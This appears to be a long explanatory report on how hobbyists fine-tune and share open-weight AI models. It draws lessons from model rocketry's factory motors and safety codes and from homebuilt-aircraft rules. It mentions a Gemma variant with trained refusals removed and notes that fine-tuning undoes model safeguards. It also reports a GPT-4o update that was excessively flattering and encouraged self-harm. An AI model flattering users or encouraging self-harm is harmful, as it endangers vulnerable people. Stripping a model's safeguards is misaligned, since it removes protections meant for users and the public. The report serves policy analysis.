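# Hobbyist Communities and Open AI Models: How Capabilities Spread and What Has Restrained Risk-Taking

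## What hobbyists do with open models, and what can restrain them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba release models this way. Businesses, researchers and many hobbyists use them. Hobbyists are people who build or modify technology mainly for interest, outside paid or institutional work. They change the models at home and usually give away the results. Amateurs have handled risky technologies before, including model rocketry, homebuilt aircraft, consumer drones, do-it-yourself biology and 3D-printed guns. The record of what they invented, what went wrong and what, if anything, restrained them is probably the best guide to which restraints change what hobbyists do with open models, and how to tell whether a restraint is working.

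In 2024 a hobbyist who publishes under the name nbeerbower further trained Mistral Nemo, an open-weight language model with 12.2 billion parameters, on two sets of literary text. In *Mistral-Nemo-Gutenberg-Doppel-12B*, nbeerbower describes the method in one line: three passes through the data on an RTX 3090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly to people who play games. The finished model and three compressed copies are on Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models.

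Nobody does this from nothing. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and the hobbyist starts from weights that somebody else has paid for. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of such a model on a much smaller set of examples. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning*, a tutorial, treats it as the same process as the original training, minus the random starting point. The examples here were pairs of passages, one of each pair marked as better, and the training nudged the model towards the better one. (Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most of their developers keep back the training data and code, and some attach conditions to use.)

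Changing every weight in a model takes more memory than most home computers have, so hobbyists mostly use a shortcut called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps each large grid of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it: W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 numbers on each side, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with short sides of 16 hold 131,072 together, less than 1% as many. The thin grids are saved as an adapter, a small file that changes the larger model's behaviour when loaded with it.

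By 2026 the same hobbyist was working on Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. The adapter that nbeerbower published in *Gemma4 Gutenberg 31B LoRA* is about 1.96 GB, against roughly 62 GB for the model at 16 bits per weight. Training took one pass through 14,816 pairs on a single Nvidia GB10, a desktop chip. The share of pairs on which the model favoured the intended passage rose from 18% to 91%, which measures how well it learned the pairs but is weak evidence that readers would like its prose. The adapter also works on close relatives of Gemma, including one from which somebody has removed the trained refusals.

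Smaller models can be fine-tuned on much more basic hardware. In *fine tuning small language models on a basic desktop pc* (2025), a blogger reports training adapters of 2 to 8 MB on an Intel mini-PC with no graphics card.

Quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely, make it easier to run a model at home. Nemo's 12.2 billion weights take about 24 GB at 16 bits each but about 6 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop with some loss of quality. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a hobbyist project that runs a much larger model, with 125 billion parameters, on gaming hardware. The model consists of 24,576 small "experts" and needs only ten of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

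### Why amateurs bother

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, has spent decades researching why people invent things without being paid to. One of his favourite examples is windsurfing. In the 1970s, a group of friends in Hawaii were trying to out-jump one another but kept coming off their boards in mid-air. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered a small experimental board they had fitted with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two, others in the group had added straps to their boards. According to von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), more than a million people windsurfed by 1998, and a large fraction of the boards on sale used the group's innovations.

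A manufacturer knows a lot about making boards, but it is hard to explain what losing one at the top of a wave feels like to someone who hasn't experienced it. Von Hippel calls such information "sticky". Users therefore tend to invent things that do something new, while manufacturers refine things whose purpose is already understood. Hiring a specialist doesn't fully solve the problem, because the specialist would rather reuse parts already in stock than build exactly what one customer wants.

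This fits home fine-tuning well. The zwischenzugs post *Fine-Tuning an AI* describes training a small model to draft emails in the blogger's own voice, something no company was going to build for him. Training cost about $1 a run on a rented graphics card, and the model then ran on a home server without one.

*Free Innovation* (von Hippel, 2017) defines a free innovation as one that consumers develop at their own expense in unpaid time and don't protect from copying. Surveys in six countries found that between 1.5% of adults (South Korea) and 6.1% (Britain) had recently made or modified a product for their own use, and over 90% of those people met both conditions. Their rewards are mostly using the product and enjoying making it. In a Finnish sample of 408 household innovators, the main motive was enjoyment and learning for 43%, using the product for 37%, helping others for 11% and selling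 for only 9%. These motives are self-reported and the surveys predate home fine-tuning, so they support the general pattern but can't settle what drives any particular model-maker. Still, *gemma2-gutenberg-27B* seems to fit the pattern. Its maker, nbeerbower, reports renting a data-centre graphics card for this larger model and adds "plz sponsor me". The model had 5,741 downloads in a month, all free.

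Hobbyists who never meant to sell a design have little reason to hide it, since they lose nothing when a stranger copies it and hiding it would take effort. Sharing can also bring improvements from other people, a reputation and occasionally a job offer. But many share selectively. In Finland, 44% of innovators were willing to reveal their work to anybody, and another 40% only to friends and others in their own networks. Von Hippel also notes that people who build medical devices that are complex or dangerous to use may show the designs only to a chosen few, without being required to, because they fear that less skilled copiers will hurt themselves.

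Hobbyists who are willing to share a design don't always get it to other people, and doing so is easier with open AI models than in older hobbies. Most free innovators make no effort to spread their work. Even among the Finns who thought their invention would be valuable to many people, only 23% had shown it to any peer. When the design is for a physical object, each adopter must still build it. For software, as von Hippel points out, the design can be the product itself. Once a hobbyist uploads a fine-tuned model, anyone can run it. Capability diffusion, the spread of a technical ability from the few who first had it to many others, then takes the hobbyist almost no extra effort.

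The remaining barrier was skill. Von Hippel expects people who lack technical ability to be shut out of free innovations, just as high prices shut out people who lack money. That barrier is coming down too. The coursework *Module 7 Assignment* has students train an adapter, merge it into its base model, document the known limitations, make a quantized copy and publish everything on Hugging Face. A student may not need to learn the steps. In Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), an AI agent picks the hardware, submits the training job and publishes the finished model.

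### The levers

A lever here is any means of changing what hobbyists do. Eight levers recur across the hobbies, and they work in quite different ways.

Community norms work because newcomers want advice, an audience and some standing from other hobbyists, who have views about what is reckless or in bad taste. Norms take few resources and influence what people do at home, where inspectors don't go, but they don't restrain someone who wants nothing from the group.

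Product design acts earlier, by making dangerous uses difficult in the product as supplied, through measures such as a sealed part, a software limit, or training a language model to refuse certain requests. Such safeguards don't depend on anyone's goodwill, but hobbyists are, more or less by definition, people who take things apart and modify them. For open-weight models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any filter shipped alongside the weights, and that enough fine-tuning undoes the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is to make safeguards tedious to remove.

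Platform rules govern what a website will host. A ban makes a file harder to find and shrinks its maker's audience. Payment firms, meaning card networks and the processors that connect websites to them, can make a site change its rules for everyone by threatening to stop serving it. This pressure can work quickly, but only where payments are involved. A hobbyist who gives files away has no income to cut off, although the site that hosts the files usually does.

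A licence can be a permit, such as a pilot's, without which an activity is illegal, or the set of terms attached to a copyrighted work. nbeerbower's Gemma adapter carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which hardly restricts use, while Meta's Llama models come with tighter conditions. A permit depends on somebody checking it, while licence terms depend on the owner noticing a breach and caring enough to pursue it, which is unlikely when someone runs a free model on a private computer.

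Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, should make hobbyists careful in advance, provided that a victim could trace the harm to a person with money. This is hard with modified models, because a company trains the model, a stranger alters it, a second stranger merges in something else and a third uses it to hurt someone. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for the result. Insurance makes the remote risk of a lawsuit matter now, through premiums and conditions of coverage. If a club's policy covers only members who follow its safety code, members have a strong reason to follow it. Where nobody requires insurance, most amateurs will presumably go without.

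Criminal penalties are difficult to enforce against hobbyists because, as von Hippel stresses, home tinkering is small in scale, scattered and private, which makes violations hard to discover. Rules on hobbyists therefore tend to work where the hobby uses a public resource. Americans may build any car they like but must meet detailed requirements to drive it on a public road, and much the same applies to aircraft in public airspace and transmitters on the radio spectrum. A language model running on a home computer uses none of these. Von Hippel's further claim that US federal agencies have no power over truly noncommercial activity seems too strong, because in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use.

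### How to tell whether a lever worked

It is easy to credit a rule with whatever happened after it. Four questions guard against this, and they apply to every case from rockets to image models:

1. Did behaviour change after the lever came into use?
2. Did it change more than in a comparable group that the lever did not touch?
3. Did the activity move elsewhere?
4. Could something else explain the change?

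The drop in uploads after a ban can overstate the ban's effect. Suppose a model-sharing site bans one kind of adapter, and monthly uploads of that kind fall from 1,000 to 200. Over the same months, uploads of a similar kind that the site still allows fall from 1,000 to 700 because people are losing interest. The ban then accounts for only 500 of the 800 fewer uploads. If 400 of those 500 adapters are uploaded to a rival site instead, which is called displacement, the real reduction is 100. The ban will also look more effective than it was if some uploaders relabel their files as the permitted kind, because that inflates the comparison group.

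When a restriction pushes people to other sources, it usually moves some of them but not all, so it can still reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from a hosting site significantly hinders many casual bad actors, though motivated ones can still find a copy. If casual users do most of the harm, a ban that some people evade may still be well worth having.

Most claims about communities fail on the fourth question. In a Japanese study that von Hippel cites, peers adopted 48.5% of the innovations whose makers belonged to a community of interest, compared with 13.3% of those whose makers did not. Communities may have helped spread the inventions, but people who join communities may also work on problems that more people share, and von Hippel suggests something similar about collaborative projects. Safety claims have the same difficulty. If club members have fewer accidents,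 the club may have made them careful, or careful people may be more likely to join. Comparing the same people before and after they joined would help, but for many hobbies nobody collected that data. Where the data are missing, we don't know whether the community made a difference, and that shouldn't be read as evidence that it failed.

### Who gets hurt, and whether a release can come back

Hobbies differ in two ways that matter here. The first is whether the harm falls on the hobbyist or on other people. Von Hippel bases his legal argument on the common-law principle that people may do as they please so long as they don't materially harm others. He would let patients experiment on themselves, knowing that some will be injured or die. The distinction matters practically as well as morally, because people who could be injured or killed themselves have a reason to listen to advice, and norms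 and training can build on it. Someone who uses a fine-tuned image model to make fake nudes of a classmate runs no physical risk. Many cases fall in between, such as a passenger in a homebuilt aircraft or a stranger who downloads a model and trusts its medical advice.

The other difference is that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work. A developer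 of open weights also can't be sure that users will install a corrected version.

Amateurs cannot recall a release either. nbeerbower could delete the Gutenberg models, but quantized copies and merges (models that blend the weights of several others) can remain after the original is gone, and nobody knows where all the copies are. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so the models that cannot be recalled keep getting more capable. Measures that take effect only after publication are weakest when a release is permanent and the harm falls on strangers.

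## Model rocketry: factory-made motors and a safety code

In the early years of backyard rocketry, the people who got hurt were usually the hobbyists themselves. Soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, thousands of American teenagers were building rockets in garages and filling them with fuel they had mixed themselves. Brown (1958), writing in *Popular Mechanics*, mentions a homemade rocket that blew up and permanently disfigured its 14-year-old builder in Texas, and two youngsters in New England who nearly died of burns when a "dead" rocket reignited. Time's *The Young Rocketeers* describes a less serious accident involving Johnny Easley and Billy Hembree, also of Texas, whose rocket fizzled and then exploded after they went back to see why.

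Many adults wanted amateur rocketry stopped, and Connecticut banned it. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1958) reported a letter in which the US National Safety Council called for an immediate ban on building amateur rockets. The American Rocket Society, whose members were professional scientists and engineers, flatly opposed the hobby, although Science and Mechanics' *How and Where to Fire Rockets Safely* (1958) notes that some of its members were helping teenagers anyway, and that high school students in Oklahoma City were firing rockets under Army supervision. It isn't clear whether Connecticut's ban changed what people did at home, and the bigger change came from people who started selling a better motor.

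### A motor that nobody had to mix

G. Harry Stine worked at White Sands, the military rocket range in New Mexico, where he answered letters from young people who wanted to build rockets. In 1957 he wrote a magazine article about rocket safety. Orville Carlisle, who ran a shoe shop in Nebraska, read it and sent him samples of an invention called the Rock-A-Chute, a small model rocket that came down by parachute. According to the Museum of Flight's *Stine, G. Harry (George Harry), 1928-1997*, the two men then opened Model Missiles, Inc., the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors, and Vernon Estes built a machine that mass-produced the motors. Stine also founded the hobby's club, which became the National Association of Rocketry.

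The motor is a sealed cartridge that the flyer replaces after each flight. It burns for a couple of seconds at most, and after a delay a small charge pushes out the parachute. By the mid-1960s the cheapest motors cost 25 cents, and a teenager who mostly wanted to see something fly had little reason to mix fuel at home. The safeguard was built into a product that was easier to use and worked better than homemade fuel, so most hobbyists had no reason to defeat it. A language model's refusals are different because they take away something some users want.

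### Two codes, rule by rule

*Be Smart! Be Safe!* (Stine, 1958) contained the hobby's first safety code, a list of 15 promises. Stine gave a reason for each because he thought a bare prohibition did no good. The code still allowed homemade motors, which is odd because his own company sold factory-made ones.

Rules 1 to 9 were mostly about fuel. Rule 1 required flyers to learn and obey local propellant laws, which protected neighbours from fire. Rules 2 and 3 required library research and adult supervision before anyone made a motor, since beginners don't know which mistakes cause explosions. Rule 4 barred liquid propellants, which can poison people as well as blow up. Rule 5 asked for general care around propellant, including no smoking, to prevent flash burns. Rule 6 forbade overheating or dropping a motor, because cracked solid fuel has more surface to burn, which raises the pressure and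 bursts the motor. Rule 7 required protective clothing and a shatterproof face shield to protect hands and eyes. Rule 8 banned the most sensitive chemicals and all high explosives, and rule 9 banned blasting caps, because people had already lost eyes, hands and teeth to them.

The other six rules covered the flight. Rule 10 required electrical ignition from a distance, so that nobody stood beside the rocket when it lit. Rule 11 kept launches away from houses and airports to protect bystanders and pilots. Rule 12 set a minimum launch angle of 60 degrees from the horizontal, since a rocket that can climb 1,000 feet will travel about 1,700 feet sideways if fired at 45 degrees. Rule 13 dealt with wind, which can tip a finned rocket over towards people. Rule 14 banned warheads and targets. Rule 15 was a general promise to behave maturely.

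The present code, the National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code*, has 11 rules.

| Present rule | Harm it prevents | 1958 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light, non-metal nose, body and fins | Shrapnel wounds if a motor bursts; heavy blows | None |
| 2. Certified factory-made motors only, never altered | Burns and blast injuries from making motors | Homemade motors allowed, under rules 2 to 9 |
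| 3. Electrical ignition, with a safety interlock and a switch that springs back to "off" | Burns from a motor that lights while someone is beside it | Rule 10 |
| 4. After a misfire, disconnect and wait 60 seconds | Burns and blast injuries from late ignition | Only Stine's comments on rule 10 |
| 5. Countdown; everyone at least 15 feet away, or 30 feet for larger motors | Burns; blows from an unstable rocket | No set distance |
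| 6. Launch within 30 degrees of vertical; blast deflector; rod end capped or above eye level | Blows to bystanders; fires; eye injuries from the rod | Rule 12, for the angle |
| 7. At most 1,500 grams, with limits on propellant and total thrust | Serious injury from any impact | None |
| 8. No targets, clouds, nearby aircraft or explosive payloads | Collisions with aircraft; blast injuries; fires | Rules 11 and 14 |
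| 9. Field size matched to the motor; wind no more than 20 mph; no dry grass by the pad | Rockets landing on people; grass fires | Rules 11 and 13 |
| 10. Parachute or streamer, with flame-resistant packing | Blows from a falling rocket; fires | None |
| 11. No retrieving rockets from power lines or tall trees | Electrocution; falls | None |

Within about a decade, a single rule about buying motors replaced eight rules about handling fuel. Estes's *Safety Code* (1970), which the association approved, allowed only factory-made motors. It also included the rules on power lines and on the end of the launch rod, which could put out the eye of someone leaning over it. UC ANR's *Model Rocketry Safety*, a University of California note for youth clubs, lists eye injuries, burnt hands and cut fingers as typical, so the present code targets the right risks.

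### One in seven, and 500 million

The best-known figure for the danger of homemade rockets comes from the association itself. *Time*'s *Birds in the Hand*, a report from the association's eighth national meet, gives the group's estimate that eight years earlier homemade rockets were killing or maiming one in seven of the "kids and laymen" who tried to mix fuel and fire a rocket. Nobody counted the people who made their own fuel, and *Time* gives no method for the estimate and no period over which the deaths and injuries occurred.

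The estimate also looks too high beside the other reports. Brown wrote of thousands of new rocketeers. If there were only 2,000, one in seven would mean nearly 300 dead or maimed, while *Time* itself mentions dozens of people blinded and burned by one common type of fuel. Many injuries may have gone unreported, but the association had been set up to replace homemade rockets and wasn't a neutral judge of them. The figure later changed in the retelling, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that backyard enthusiasts injured themselves "as much as seven out of 10 times."

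The modern figure uses a different denominator, the number of flights with factory-made motors. The National Association of Rocketry's *Sport Rocketry*, a handout for officials, cites "well over 500 million flights" without a death caused by the flight of a rocket, but doesn't explain how the flights were counted. The association's current safety page, *Rocket Safety*, still gives "over 500 million", although at the handout's own rate of 12 million flights a year the total should grow by 120 million every decade. Estes (2012) claims 325 million successful launches with its own motors. Such totals probably start from sales, and a manufacturer knows how many motors it has sold but not how many flew or how well.

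Calling all 500 million flights successful is certainly too generous. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), a training course for launch officials, gives a failure rate of 8.5% in a review of 6,169 flights. Three-quarters of the failures involved the parachute or other recovery system. At that rate, more than 40 million of the 500 million flights would have failed in some way. Club flights include more ambitious rockets than a child's first kit, so the true number is probably lower, but it must still be in the millions. The hobby is safe mainly because a failed rocket is usually light and people are usually standing back from it.

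The claim about deaths no longer holds either. In 2015 Mike Bentley, an experienced scout leader, died after another adult's rocket struck him during a race at a scout launch. According to the blog Model Rocket Building (2015), both rockets in the race probably met the code's weight and power limits. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017) mentions a recent death from a model rocket, presumably this one, and several injuries from larger rockets. It also lists five people electrocuted in 15 years while trying to get rockets down from power lines, whom a count of deaths "caused by the flight" leaves out. At 12 million flights a year, that is one power-line death per 36 million flights, still a very good record.

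There is little independent data on injuries. *Model rocket engine burn injuries* (Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, 1994) found reports of 18 burns from model rocketry between 1975 and 1992 in a federal database of emergency-room visits. The database covers only a sample of hospitals (100 in 2024, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs it), so the national total would be higher. If each report stood for, very roughly, 50 to 100 cases, there were 50 to 100 burns a year. Estes and the *Los Angeles Times* put the number of users at one to two million a year, so the annual risk of a burn that needed hospital treatment would be between one in 10,000 and one in 40,000. Eighteen reports are too few for a precise estimate, and other injuries would add to the risk, but even a risk ten times higher would be far below one in seven.

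So factory motors were almost certainly far safer than home mixing, but nobody can say how many times safer. Lynch and colleagues found that children aged 11 to 15 were most at risk and often misused the products, and they still wanted a legal age limit and better labels.

### Which lever did it?

Factory-made motors, the safety code, fire laws and club insurance all contributed to the fall in accidents, and the first two arrived almost together. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because the craze passed. The University of Houston's *Rocketry* points out that by 1960 the first generation of rocket boys had gone to college.

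Club membership is the easiest of these to check. The association had 2,000 members when Estes alone was taking in about $1.3 million a year. In the early 2000s it and the other national club, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, had about 9,000 members between them, according to Case Briefs Co's *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco And Firearms*. That is less than 1% of the million or more users, so club discipline and members' insurance can't explain why children in parks rarely get hurt.

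The code reached many more people because manufacturers put it in the box, but that doesn't show how many followed it. Power lines are the best test, since no motor can stop a person from climbing after a rocket and the rule is the only safeguard. People kept dying this way, though the association stresses that none of the five deaths happened at a club launch. That may be weak evidence for supervision. If clubs hosted, say, 5% of all flights, there would be a 77% chance of no club deaths among the five even if supervision did nothing.

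A factory-made motor protects everyone who buys one, including those who throw away the leaflet. The National Association of Rocketry's *Trained Safety Officer Program* calls manufactured motors a major factor in the safety record and names safety procedures as another. For small rockets, the motors seem to have mattered more than the procedures, though the evidence is mostly the size of the change and the fact that few flyers were supervised.

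The law helped mainly by letting people buy the safer product. After Sputnik, the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose model codes states often turn into law, urged legislation to prevent amateur rocket accidents. Stine then served on its pyrotechnics committee for 20 years. Its code for model rocketry dates from 1968, and most states have adopted it. Federal agencies also made exceptions, so shops can sell the motors to children, the post office can carry them, and flyers need no clearance from air traffic control. The fire codes now influence the club's rules more than the club influences the fire codes. Lubliner (2024), in *Launch Fever*, a column by the association's safety chairman, explains that the club's codes are abridged versions of the fire codes. A committee of hobbyists, manufacturers, enforcement officials, testing laboratories and insurers maintains the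 fire codes.

The minimum age for buying small motors still varies by state. It is 14 in California and 10 in North Dakota. New Jersey and Rhode Island once required buyers to be 21, but later lowered the minimum to 14 and 16 respectively. Comparing burns before and after those changes would have tested Lynch and colleagues' proposal. Canada deregulated model rocketry in 1979, and Estes quotes the country's chief inspector of explosives as having received no reports of disabling accidents in approved activities.

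Factory-made motors and the safety code don't protect strangers from fire very well. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that a 15-year-old in Yorba Linda, California, misfired a model rocket and started a 7,000-acre brush fire. The motor presumably worked as designed.

### More power, and a licence from the club

Some hobbyists wanted bigger rockets. By the late 1980s, according to Popular Science's *The Biggest Bang*, significant numbers of amateurs were building rockets too big to be called models. Motors are classed by letter, and each letter's maximum total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) is twice that of the letter before. Model rocket motors stop at G, and an O motor can have 256 times the impulse of a G.

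Light construction no longer prevents dangerous impacts at this size. According to the association's training course, a 40-pound rocket descending under an open parachute at 30 feet per second carries about 759 joules, roughly the energy of a bullet from a .357 Magnum. One rocket that went through the roof of an SUV had about 7,700 joules. A model rocket at the weight limit, descending at 20 feet per second, carries about 28 joules.

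The clubs restrict the person as well as the motor. Flyers of high-power rockets must be adults, except in supervised junior programmes, and must be certified. Level 1 certification covers H and I motors, level 2 covers J to L, and level 3 covers M and above. To move up a level, a member must successfully fly a rocket of the new class. The first rule in the National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocket Safety Code* (2012) is to stay within one's certification. Sellers of the larger motors generally ask for certification too, so it works like a licence even though a private club issues it.

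Insurance gives hobbyists another reason to follow the rules. Landowners often won't lend a field without it, and the association's members get $5 million of liability cover. Under the code of the Tripoli Rocketry Association (2024), coverage depends on following the code. A big rocket also needs a lot of open land and permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to use the airspace, which organisers apply for more than 45 days ahead. Someone who breaks the rules can therefore lose their insurance, their launch field and their access to the airspace. These penalties hardly affect small rockets, because a child can launch one in a park without any of the three.

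At each launch a range safety officer can refuse any rocket, and nobody may overrule the refusal. The clubs also collect data on failures, which few hobbies do. One club in northern Virginia recorded 374 (7%) of its 5,092 flights between 2007 and 2009 as unsafe. A 2005 study by the association led to changes in its high-power code, and the National Fire Protection Association's *Code for High Power Rocketry* (2008) adopted the study's findings on parachutes, launch equipment, sites and spectator distances. There doesn't seem to be a published injury rate per high-power flight, so it's hard to say how much certification achieves.

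### The clubs against the explosives bureau

Most high-power motors burn a propellant known as APCP, which the federal government put on its first list of explosives in 1971. For years this made little difference to hobbyists. In 1994, the bureau now called the ATF, which enforces the explosives laws, told a motor manufacturer that only motors with up to 62.5 grams of propellant were exempt from those laws. Anyone using more could need a federal permit and approved storage. The dispute therefore began before the September 11 attacks, although members of a Tulsa club later blamed it on overreach after them (Stokes and Howell, 2009).

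The two national clubs sued the ATF in 2000, and their case depended on how fast APCP burns. The law defines an explosive as something whose main purpose is to "function by explosion", and the ATF argued that APCP does so because it deflagrates, meaning that it burns much faster than ordinary things. The clubs replied that, according to the bureau's own sources, deflagration happens at metres per second. The fastest APCP on record burned at about 102 millimetres per second, roughly a tenth of the lowest speed that would count.

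The ATF won on this point in 2004 and lost on appeal in 2006. In *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (FindLaw), the judges objected that the bureau had never defined "much faster" and had no measurements of the propellant as hobbyists use it. They did not rule that APCP is harmless or that it isn't an explosive. They sent the question back to the bureau, which reaffirmed its answer that October.

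In March 2009 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the classification because the bureau had dismissed contrary evidence without explaining why. The order, *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009), adds that ending the classification did not appear to pose a serious threat to public safety. ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) then confirmed that nobody needed a federal permit for APCP, although igniters and some black powder products remained regulated.

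The ruling removed the permit requirement but left the clubs' own rules in place, so it could have shown whether the permits had been preventing accidents. The association's 2017 briefing mentions several recent injuries from high-power rockets, but they can't be attributed to the ruling without the number of flights before and after 2009.

### What amateurs invented, and where the experimenters went

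Amateurs contributed most to rocketry before factory-made motors existed. Scientific American's *About the activities and the trials of amateur rocket experimenters* (1957) traces the modern hobby to a German group of 1927. By 1931 the group had a liquid-fuel rocket that could climb about a mile. Its members came to include Wernher von Braun, who later designed the rockets that took Americans to the Moon. The teenagers who took up rocketry after Sputnik mostly rediscovered known results. Members of the Reaction Research Society, a California club that made its own motors, admitted to Brown that most of their findings were already well known at Cape Canaveral.

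Model rocketry's own inventions were a cheap, safe motor and a reusable rocket that a child could fly. The hobby also trains people. The Space Review describes a national contest in which about 100 student teams designed rockets to carry two raw eggs to exactly 1,500 feet and return them unbroken. For safety, the teams had to use commercial motors. The association says the hobby has drawn two generations into technical careers, which is plausible, though many of those teenagers were surely interested in engineering already. Some hobbyists build much larger rockets, and in 2004 a team led by the former stuntman Ky Michaelson sent a 21-foot rocket about 70 miles up, into space.

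The ban on homemade motors pushed experimenters out of the National Association of Rocketry, whose *Safety Information* separates "sport rocketry" from "amateur rocketry", meaning anything with homemade motors or propellant. But experimenters could join other groups. The Reaction Research Society had already fired more than 300 rockets in 15 years without an accident, using a blockhouse, trenches and sirens. That suggests that strict supervision can make homemade motors much less dangerous, although a clean record over 300 firings is compatible with a true rate of about one accident in 100, far worse than that of factory motors.

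Tripoli went further and let experienced members use homemade motors again. They may fly these "research" motors at club launches if they hold level 2 certification or higher, which they can't earn with a homemade motor. In 1958, by contrast, a beginner could make a motor after some reading and with an adult's help. Tripoli also limits the types of propellant, bans casings that could break into sharp pieces and bars research motors sold for profit. Phoenix New Times' *Let's Do Launch* follows Dennis Lamothe, a postal worker, as he loads three 40-pound motors from his garage in Florida into a rocket two storeys high.

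Others built rockets without any contact with a club. In 2016 Bernard Moon, an 18-year-old student in Thousand Oaks, California, died after a homemade rocket exploded at a school. The hobby blog Rocketn00b's *Thousand Oaks "Model Rocket" Accident* (2016) objected to news reports that called it a model rocket. The objection was correct by the hobby's definition, but that definition also keeps deaths like Moon's out of the hobby's safety record. NASA's *Model Rocket Safety* warns that students die or suffer serious injuries every year while mixing their own fuel, but gives no figures. Without a count of the people who still mix their own fuel, nobody can tell how many the factory motor and the clubs drew away from doing so.

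## Homebuilt aircraft: inspection, test flying and volunteer advisers

Homebuilt aircraft are easier to count than homemade rockets because they must be registered to fly legally in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aircraft accidents, also studied them thoroughly in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). The hobby is therefore one of the better places to check whether advice from fellow hobbyists prevents accidents.

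### The bargain

A company that wants to sell finished light aircraft must normally show the Federal Aviation Administration that the design meets detailed safety standards. Since 1952 amateurs have been exempt, provided they build the major portion themselves for education or recreation. The FAA interprets "major portion" as more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks, so people call the requirement the 51-percent rule. If a kit maker has already done 40% of the work, the builder may pay other people to do less than 10%.

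This rule makes more sense as a limit on who gets the exemption than as a safety measure, since a beginner may well do worse work than a factory. It stops companies from selling unapproved aircraft under a hobbyist's name. The FAA checks whether a kit leaves the buyer enough of the work, but doesn't evaluate whether the kit is airworthy.

When the aircraft is finished, an FAA inspector, or a private person authorised by the FAA, examines it once and reads the builder's logs. Until 1990 the FAA also required an inspection before the builder covered the frame. The aircraft then goes through a period of test flying, usually 40 hours, or 25 if the FAA has approved the engine and propeller combination. During this period the pilot must stay over open water or thinly populated land and may carry only people essential to the flight.

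The builder ends the test period by writing in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and safe, and the FAA doesn't check the claim. The pilot may then carry passengers, but not for money, and a placard must warn them that the aircraft is amateur-built and doesn't meet the federal standards for ordinary aircraft. The pilot must avoid densely populated areas unless the aircraft is high enough to make a safe emergency landing. So the rules protect people on the ground mainly by keeping the aircraft away from them, while passengers get a warning and the pilot accepts the risk.

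Britain's rules were much stricter when the NTSB compared the two systems. A government test pilot had to approve the test programme and the competence of whoever would fly it, and then accept the results. The study compares countries' rules but not their accident rates, which might have shown what the extra supervision achieved.

### Volunteer advisers, and what the hobby invented

A small group of builders founded the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) in 1953, and by 2012 it had nearly 170,000 members. It runs two volunteer programmes. Technical Counselors are experienced builders, restorers or mechanics who look over a member's project and suggest corrections. Flight Advisors help a builder or buyer plan the first flight, find an instructor and decide what training to get. Neither kind of volunteer can forbid a flight, whereas the safety officer at a rocket launch can.

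In its slides *Experimental-Amateur Built Aircraft Safety*, EAA advises builders to consider letting a more experienced pilot make the first flights. But in an EAA survey, 79% of people who had finished an aircraft had made the first flight themselves.

Homebuilders have contributed quite a lot to wider aviation. In the 1970s Burt Rutan popularised a way of making an airframe without expensive moulds, by carving foam to shape and covering it with glass fibre and resin. Factories use moulds, so they didn't copy the method exactly, but some manufacturers started out selling composite kits. Alan and Dale Klapmeier, the founders of Cirrus, sold a composite kit called the VK-30 before they developed the SR20, a factory-built aircraft that the FAA approved in 1998.

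Cheap electronic flight displays are another example. Dynon sold them for homebuilts. In 2016 the FAA let owners of some factory-built aircraft install one under an approval that EAA had obtained.

### How dangerous was it?

The NTSB compared homebuilts with other small piston aircraft, gliders and balloons on personal and business flights. The table gives the rates for 2010.

| 2010 | Homebuilt | Comparable aircraft | Ratio |
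|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 | 1.6 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

The gap is smaller per aircraft because the average homebuilt flew about 42 hours that year, compared with 58 for the others. Over the decade from 2001, homebuilts' fatal accident rate per hour averaged about four times that of the comparison group.

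The weak point in this comparison is the flight hours, which come from a voluntary survey of owners. Kitplanes magazine objected, correctly, that errors in the hours can badly distort the rate for such a small fleet. But homebuilders would have had to fly about 3 million hours in 2010, not the reported 0.9 million, to erase the gap in fatal accident rates. The NTSB also thought its method overstated the comparison group's accident rate, so the real gap may have been wider.

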